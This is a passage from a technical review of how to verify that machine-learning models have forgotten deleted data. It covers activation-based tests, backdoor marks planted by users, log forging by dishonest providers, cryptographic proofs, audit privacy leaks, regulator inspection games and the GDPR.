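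The cocker spaniel photograph also shows why the 7.8% figure is uncertain. At the width that first revealed its deletion, the test wrongly flagged 2 of 50 models that had kept the photograph. Even if deletions left no trace outside the 36 combinations, about 4% would look like detections at that width by chance, and the researchers tried ten widths, which makes false detections more likely. Each detection also depends on a single retrained model. Chance could therefore account for a good part of the 7.8%, and retraining several models without the same photograph would show how much.

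The missed deletions matter whatever the exact figure, because a provider who deleted nothing would get the same result.

The researchers also fitted a sparse autoencoder to the activations they already had. It rewrites each set of activations as a few active features from a much larger list, and they compared those features before and after deletion. In all four settings, which covered language and image models, comparing features from the widest autoencoder, the one with the longest list, detected more deletions than comparing the raw activations. The autoencoder makes some differences already present in the activations easier for a simple test to find.

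### How many measurements a general test needs

The paper also proves a lower limit on what a tester must observe to be able to check any of n possible deletions. Suppose the tester reduces each comparison between the models to d numbers and computes a separate score for every record, as a weighted sum of those numbers. Each score should be 1 when its own record is deleted, and no larger than ρ, in either direction, when any other record is deleted. Then

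d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

With 1,000 records and a cross-response ρ of 10%, the right-hand side is 1,000/10.99, so the tester needs at least 91 numbers. Allowing no cross-response raises the minimum to 1,000. This is because each deletion must move the measurements in its own direction, and a space with few dimensions has room for only a few directions that are nearly at right angles. For 1,000 records and the 36 combinations visible in the pet classifier's outputs, at least one score would respond to a wrong deletion at least 16% as strongly as to the right one.

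When ρ is 10%, this limit levels off at 100, however many records there are. A second bound in the paper grows with the logarithm of n, but it contains an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to calculate an actual number.

A test can use enough numbers and still perform poorly. In the colour and shape task, the separate counts provide 30 independent numbers, for which the formula gives a minimum cross-response of 17%. The actual cross-response was 77.5%, compared with 0.4% for pair counts. The proof also applies only to weighted sums, and a more flexible rule might need fewer numbers. The limit matters to a regulator who wants a single standard test that works for whoever makes the next request, but not to an auditor who wants to check only one participant's record.

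### When half a deletion looks complete

A test can also miss a partly fulfilled request when the request covers several records. Suppose a couple ask a clinic to delete records 1 and 2, but the clinic deletes 1 and 3 by mistake. An auditor may have validated the test by checking that it approves the deletion of 1 and 2 and rejects the deletion of 3 and 4. A test that checks only whether record 1 is gone would pass that validation, but it would also approve the clinic's mistake.

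The researchers calculated how well the best possible weighted sum could do for all 120 pairs from a set of 16 records. When the comparison included only deletions that spared both requested records, the strongest false response could be as low as 14% of the response to the full deletion. When it also included deletions that removed one of the two, no weighted sum could bring the strongest false response below 43%. For groups of three with two removed, the minimum was 59%. If the tester allows a false response of at most 25%, every pair can be tested against unrelated deletions, but none can be tested when partial deletions are included.

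These figures come from an idealised model in which every record has the same weight and the scores are again weighted sums. More generally, though, an auditor should validate a test on incomplete deletions of the same request as well as on unrelated ones.

### Comparing activations with a retrained model

Two recent tests use internal activations to judge an unlearned model. Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, compare it with a retrained one. For each record, they take the activations just before the final layer in both models and compute their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Their main measure is

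gap = average similarity of the forgotten records − median similarity of the retained records

If unlearning worked, the two models should agree on the forgotten records as closely as on the retained ones, so the gap should be about 0. A negative gap suggests that something remains. The researchers tested four unlearning methods with three sizes of forget set on ten tabular datasets. All of them passed the usual output tests on average, with membership inference close to chance, but the gap was significantly negative in 10 of the 12 combinations.

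The gaps are tiny, between about −0.0008 and −0.0047, and most of them may come from the formula. It compares one group's average with the other's median, and an average can be lower than a median even when the two groups are identical. After fine-tuning with a 1% forget set, the gap was −0.0011. The retained records' average was about 0.0013 below their median, so a random handful of them would have failed by at least as much. When Cosma and Finke used the average for both groups, only 3 of 12 combinations were significant, whereas a comparable analysis with the median had found all 12 significant. The sign reversed in 5 of the 12.

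To defend the median, they compared pairs of retrained models and found that the gaps centred on zero. But the models in each pair started from different random weights, while in the main experiment they deliberately started the original and retrained models from the same weights. The check therefore doesn't show that the gap would be zero there.

The measure also depends on how the models were trained. The main results come from training on the whole dataset at every step, which no one does with large models. With ordinary small batches, the gap turned positive for three of the four methods. The researchers acknowledge that this invalidates the baseline, so the measure is of little use for auditing an ordinary neural network.

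RULER's other measure needs no retrained model. For each forgotten record, it finds the most similar retained record and ranks that similarity among the corresponding similarities for retained records, with 0.5 being typical. In a network trained to classify faces by gender, the people in the forget set had average ranks of 0.73 to 0.94 before unlearning, and no tested method brought the rank to 0.5. Cosma and Finke interpret this as memory of individual identities. On the tabular data, however, retrained models deviated from 0.5 about as much as unlearned ones did, because some records are more typical than others. A rank of 0.94 is therefore hard to interpret until someone measures the rank of the same people in a face network that was never trained on them.

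### Comparing activations before and after

Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV) doesn't need a retrained model either. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, compare the original model with the unlearned one and ask whether the forgotten records changed more than similar retained records did. They measure four kinds of change:

- which units respond most strongly to the record
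- the direction of its activations as a whole
- which other examples are its nearest neighbours
- how close it is to examples of the same class, relative to what is normal in that model

The test estimates how much difference chance would produce by repeatedly shuffling the labels "forgotten" and "retained" and recalculating the four measures. It accepts the model if at least two kinds of change clearly exceed that level. On three image datasets, RUV gave the expected verdict for 98.9% of requests to remove a class and 94.9% of requests to remove individual images. It also rejected more than 99% of submissions in which the provider had only disguised the answers.

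Zhou and colleagues treat "accept" as the expected verdict for any model on which somebody ran an unlearning method, including SCRUB and other approximate methods that can leave traces of the data. Their accuracy therefore measures whether RUV detects that unlearning took place, not whether the data's influence is gone.

In an experiment with incomplete deletions, the researchers retrained models after removing only part of the requested data, then audited the whole request. When they removed a quarter of the data, RUV accepted 7% of the models for class deletions and 4% for deletions of individual images. When they removed three quarters, it accepted 84% and 65%. A provider who left a quarter of the requested records in the training data would therefore usually pass.

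### Whether the model uses what changed

A more general objection to all tests of this kind is that a model's activations can change without changing what the model does. Suppose a network represents a photograph as (1, 0) and its final layer has weights (2, 0), so the output is 2. If further training changes the representation to (0, 1) and the weights to (0, 2), the output is still 2, even though the cosine similarity between the two representations is 0, which would normally suggest a complete change.

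RUV has some protection against this. A change like the one in the example would affect retained and forgotten records alike, and the test measures only the difference between them. Zhou and colleagues also tried three kinds of training that should not count as unlearning. RUV rejected 95–99% of models trained further on all the data, and 94–98% of models that had unlearned different records. The most relevant control was extra training on the forgotten records with their correct labels, which strengthens the model's memory of them. RUV rejected 93–97% of those models.

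The last control may have been too easy, because the original model had probably fitted those records already and extra training would have moved their activations very little. A harder control would move the activations a long way without removing any information. In the pet classifier, 476 of the 512 dimensions have no effect on the predicted probabilities, so a photograph's activations could shift in those dimensions without changing any prediction. RUV might well accept such a model as having forgotten the photograph.

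The reverse mistake is also possible, because a trace that RULER or a wider view of the activations reveals may lie entirely in dimensions that the final layer ignores. Cosma and Finke report finding no exploitable risk when a classifier returns only its predictions. The trace could matter more if a provider sells access to the activations or somebody trains a new final layer on them, as in the flower experiment described earlier. It would then be evidence against a claim that nobody can recover the information, but not against a claim about the current model's predictions.

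To find out whether a model uses a trace, a tester has to change the trace and watch the output. For example, the tester could erase the direction in which forgotten and retained records differ and run both groups through the network again. If the predictions for the forgotten records hardly change, the model was not relying on that direction. Neither RULER nor RUV includes such a step. Lizzo and Heck came closer by removing the weight components shared across languages and measuring what the model could still answer.

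## Audits by outsiders who cannot trust the provider

An auditor who compares activations or error rates usually takes the provider's word that they come from the model in use. A provider who wants to pass without making the model forget the data can submit one model and deploy another. It can also run several tests and publish only the favourable results, as Xue and colleagues warn. Because the deletion request names the records the auditor will ask about, the provider could adjust the model's answers about those records alone. The paraphrase screen tends to accept suppressed models, and a provider could deliberately exploit that weakness.

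### Marks that only the user knows

Users can hide something in their data and look for it later. In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020) proposed a backdoor, a pattern that makes a model give a chosen answer whenever it appears.

For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a user picks four pixel values at random and sets them to the maximum in half of her pictures. She also relabels those pictures with a randomly chosen class, say "frog". A model trained on them learns to classify marked pictures as "frog". Before she asks for deletion, she sends the model new marked pictures to measure how often the mark produces that label. She also tests a different random mark that she never submitted, to measure how often a mark succeeds by chance. After the deletion, she tests her own mark again. She has to query anonymously, or the provider could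 prepare special answers for her.

Take a small case from the paper. The mark works on 80% of queries if the provider kept her data and on 10% if it deleted them, and she sends five marked pictures. If r is the success rate, the chance of exactly k successes is

(number of ways to choose k of 5) · r^k · (1 − r)^(5 − k)

For an honest provider, the chance of three or more successes is 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001, or about 0.9%. The table shows how the errors change with the number of successes she requires before accusing the provider.

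| Successes needed for an accusation | Honest provider accused | Dishonest provider cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26.3% |

More queries reduce both errors. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, one user in twenty marked half of their pictures, and the model's ordinary accuracy fell only from 91.0% to 90.5%. The marks worked on 95.7% of queries when the provider had kept the data and on 7.8% when it had removed the data. With 30 queries and a limit of one false accusation in a thousand, the calculated chance of clearing a dishonest provider is about 4 × 10⁻²⁴.

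That figure applies if every user's mark works at the average rate. When Sommer and colleagues allowed for differences between users, the chance was 3.8% for one user and below 0.001% for three who pooled their results. A few users would also have accused an honest provider, because their marks worked on a model that had never been trained on their data. Somebody else had probably chosen a similar mark and the same label.

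The method does not work for data that people released unmarked, because the mark has to be in the copy the model trains on. The UK Biobank participant could not have mislabelled her own medical record, and the councillor could not have marked the article about his debts because he did not write it. Each user also needs at least a few dozen examples, so someone with a single record could not use the method.

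### Passing the test without forgetting

Sommer and colleagues also tested a provider who tries to defeat the audit with Neural Cleanse, which searches for small patterns that trigger a label and retrains the model to ignore them. On CIFAR-10, the marks still worked on 75.9% of queries, and the provider's calculated chance of escaping detection in 30 queries was about one in seven million. A better defence might remove the marks altogether, but Sommer and colleagues argue that users would notice, because their marks would fail even before they requested deletion.

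This reply does not cover a provider who waits for the deletion request before looking for the mark. By then the user has confirmed that her mark works, and the request tells the provider which records to search. The provider could then train the model to ignore the mark while keeping whatever else it learned from her pictures.

*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) describes a subtler way to cheat, in which the provider retrains the model without the marked records but chooses batches from the retain set that imitate their effect on the original training. The mark disappears because the model never trains on it, yet the provider keeps some of the benefit of the data. The finding also applies to checks that replay the provider's training log.

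Some later verifiers do not need marked data. *TAPE* (2025) compares the model before and after unlearning and estimates from the difference how much private information the update removed, so it needs no role in the original training. But the provider, who may be dishonest, supplies both models, and comparing them does not show that customers use the updated one. An auditor with anonymous access to the live service could at least check whether its answers match the updated model's.

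### Why the weights cannot show that data was not used

A provider might offer its complete training log instead, with the weights it saved at each step and the batch it used to reach the next. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that even this would not prove that the model had never trained on a record. Their argument has five steps:

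1. A training step depends on its batch only through the average gradient.
2. Two different batches can have almost the same average gradient.
3. An auditor who recomputes a step has to tolerate small differences, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware.
4. The provider can therefore take each batch that contained the withdrawn record, write a batch of retained examples in its place, and leave the saved weights alone.
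5. The edited log passes the check and does not contain the record, although the model is exactly the one that trained on it.

Suppose the gradient for one weight is 0.5000 with the withdrawn record in the batch and 0.4996 with the substitute. At a learning rate of 0.1, the updated weight differs by 0.00004. An auditor who tolerates differences of up to 0.0001 would accept the substitute.

The provider already has a genuine log and needs to alter only a few steps. With 50,000 images in batches of 100, a given image appears in one step out of 500. The auditor starts each check from the saved weights, so small errors never add up. Inventing a whole log would be much harder, because those errors would grow over a long training run.

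As Bourtoule and colleagues noted, different datasets can lead to the same weights, and an outsider cannot rely on a log that the provider can edit to learn which one it used. Thudi and colleagues say this makes approximate unlearning ill-defined, since a provider could satisfy the definition by doing nothing.

That conclusion is too strong for certified unlearning, which compares how often unlearning and retraining produce each kind of model. Some sequence of retained batches may lead to the original weights, but ordinary random sampling might almost never produce that sequence. Thudi and colleagues answer that a provider could change the sampling rule until the probabilities match. But somebody would have to consult the withdrawn record to design such a rule, so the retraining used for comparison would no longer be ordinary training on the retain set. Forging the log also doesn't change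 the model's behaviour, so if the original model can recite the record, it still can afterwards.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) objects on more practical grounds that existing attacks match gradients only approximately. An auditor with a tight tolerance will notice a mismatch larger than the normal noise of recomputation. An exact forgery needs a different batch with the same gradient for every weight. Finding one means solving a system of linear equations, and the usual search methods do not get close enough. Exact substitutes exist in easy cases, such as when the retain set contains a duplicate of the deleted record.

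How freely a forger can substitute data therefore depends on the tolerance, and Thudi and colleagues do not settle how large it should be. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) studies this dependence mathematically, for replacing one record and for replacing a whole batch. *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds that the substitute batch need not be the same size as the original, which gives the forger more options.

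Even if an auditor could reproduce a log exactly, it would show only that the recorded batches lead to the recorded weights, not how the provider chose the batches. A provider could pick batches that imitate the deleted data and still submit an accurate log. The evidence therefore has to cover the procedure, including the starting weights and the rule for drawing batches. For instance, an outsider could supply the random seed after the deletion request, so that the provider would have to retrain and could not search for batches that imitate the deleted data.

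### Proving that the provider ran the procedure

*Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) describes two technologies that produce evidence of this kind. A protocol by Eisenhofer and co-authors uses SNARKs, short cryptographic proofs that a stated program turned certain inputs into a certain output. Another protocol, by Weng and co-authors, uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor.

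In a cryptographic scheme, the provider publishes a fingerprint of its training data and cannot later produce different data with the same fingerprint. After a deletion, it publishes a new fingerprint and a new model, with a proof that the agreed unlearning program produced that model from the fingerprinted data without the deleted record. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the data or the weights. If the provider uses trusted hardware instead, the chip signs a statement of which program it ran and its output, and the auditor has to trust the chip's maker.

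Either method shows that the provider ran a particular computation, but that computation may not make the model forget. Gradient ascent, for example, left clear traces in the image classifiers that Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited. The provider may also have kept a second copy of the record under another name, or started from weights already trained on it. Customers may be using a different model from the one in the proof. If the program accepts any list of batches the provider supplies, the proof is valid even when the batches were chosen to deceive. *zkUnlearner* therefore treats resistance to forging as a separate requirement.

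A cryptographic proof requires the provider to do extra computation for every step it covers. Full retraining gives the best evidence of forgetting, but it has the most steps and so takes the most computation to prove. A brief approximate update takes less, but someone still has to show that the update works. Sommer and colleagues listed further drawbacks in 2020: such systems need trusted parties and are often attacked successfully, and many schemes require a detailed view of the computation, which can make it impossible to keep the model secret.

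### What the audit reveals about other people

Testing by query avoids these drawbacks but may expose people who never asked for their data to be deleted. Tang and colleagues study an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about whose data is in the retain set, the data the model is meant to keep. The provider may cheat by making only a fraction h of the weight change that honest unlearning requires, from 0 for no change to 1 for the full change.

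Let α be the chance that a cheating provider passes and α′ the chance that an honest one fails. Let β be the auditor's advantage in guessing whether a particular person's record is in the retain set, where 0 is pure guessing and 1 is certainty. For models with a convex error function, and questions chosen without that person in mind, they prove that

β ≥ min(κ, 1) · (1 − α − α′) − error terms

κ = |ρ| / (1 − h) · (pull of the person's record) / (combined pull of the forget set)

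The "pull" is how strongly data moves the weights, and ρ measures how closely the two pulls align in direction. If a withdrawn patient and a retained one have similar records, questions that detect what remains of the withdrawn patient's data also pick up the retained patient's data.

Detecting a small shortfall takes more precise measurements than detecting a large one, and more precise measurements reveal more. In one simulation, κ was 2.96 when the provider had done nine tenths of the work. The formula gives about 0.59 for half the work and 0.30 for none. If α and α′ add up to 10%, and ignoring the error terms, β is at least 0.27 when the provider has done none of the work, 0.53 for half and 0.90 for nine tenths. An auditor who started at even odds would guess correctly about 64%, 77% and 95% of the time, respectively.

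This record was chosen for study, and for most retained records ρ was close to zero. Larger forget sets also weakened the effect. One of the error terms shrinks no faster than the trace the auditor is looking for, so the formula may give no guarantee about a record that is only loosely similar to the forget set. The proof does not extend to neural networks, but the researchers saw the same pattern in them. As the auditor asked more questions, its verdicts and its guesses about retained records both became more accurate. The leak was larger when the deleted images and the target all came from one class.

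Adding noise to the answers does not help, because it hides the provider's cheating along with the retained records, and an auditor can offset it with more queries. An audit adds more risk when the auditor gets more detailed answers than customers do. If the public service already returns the same probabilities, a customer could learn as much as the auditor.

Auditors who can compare the models from before and after unlearning learn even more. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, built an attack that uses both models to sort examples into forgotten, retained and never seen. On one set of photographs it scored 95.6% overall, even though the provider had used exact unlearning by sharding. They also report that an older attack on a single model recognised 80.3% of the retained CIFAR-10 images before retraining and 90.9% afterwards. This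 second result is harder to interpret because the comparison doesn't include a false alarm rate, so the attack may simply have labelled more images as training data.

Differentially private training does not guarantee that examples stay protected after unlearning. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) checked both unlearned and retained examples and found that most existing unlearning algorithms did not protect them satisfactorily.

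### How often to inspect

A regulator also has to decide how much testing is worth paying for. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, treat this as a game between the regulator and a provider who unlearns only as well as it has to. The provider chooses ε, and more thorough unlearning makes its model worse:

loss in model quality = G · s² / ε

Here s is the share of the training data that people want deleted, and G is a constant that depends on the model. The regulator chooses how many tests to run. If the provider fails any of them, it pays a fine and has to unlearn properly.

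Lin and colleagues conclude that the regulator may do best to inspect less as deletion requests increase. Doubling s quadruples the loss at the same ε, so the provider chooses a larger ε, which makes its careless work easier to detect. If each independent test has a 10% chance of catching the provider, ten tests have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of catching it at least once. If the chance per test rises to 30%, three tests have a 66% chance.

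In this model, fewer inspections save the regulator money but leave people's data less well protected than before, so the result doesn't show that a lighter regime serves those people better. The calculation also assumes that tests fail independently. Repeated questions to one model probably tend to miss the same things, so extra tests would add less than calculated. If a single bad result fails a provider, ten tests with a 1% false-alarm rate each would wrongly fail almost 10% of honest providers.

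They also find that regulators get better value by announcing how intensively they will inspect, because providers then adjust in advance. This applies to the number of tests but not their content, because a provider who knew the questions could suppress those answers and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

### What the law asks for

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation sets out a right to erasure, and Article 5 requires whoever controls the data to be able to show compliance. Neither article mentions trained models or specifies what would prove that a model has forgotten a person's data. According to Lin and colleagues, data protection authorities in the EU can inspect AI systems and penalise violations. They add that the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates these authorities, is looking into how unlearning could support compliance.

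The Board's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, sets a related standard for when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The chance of extracting that data from the model or obtaining it through queries must be insignificant, considering all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. A claim to meet this standard is a version of the recoverability claim, not the counterfactual one, and attack tests and documentation can support it.

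A regulator can avoid the need to test for forgetting by ordering the provider to delete the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission did this in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo app that had kept users' pictures after they closed their accounts. After such an order, somebody still has to verify that the provider kept no copy of the model and did not use it to train another.
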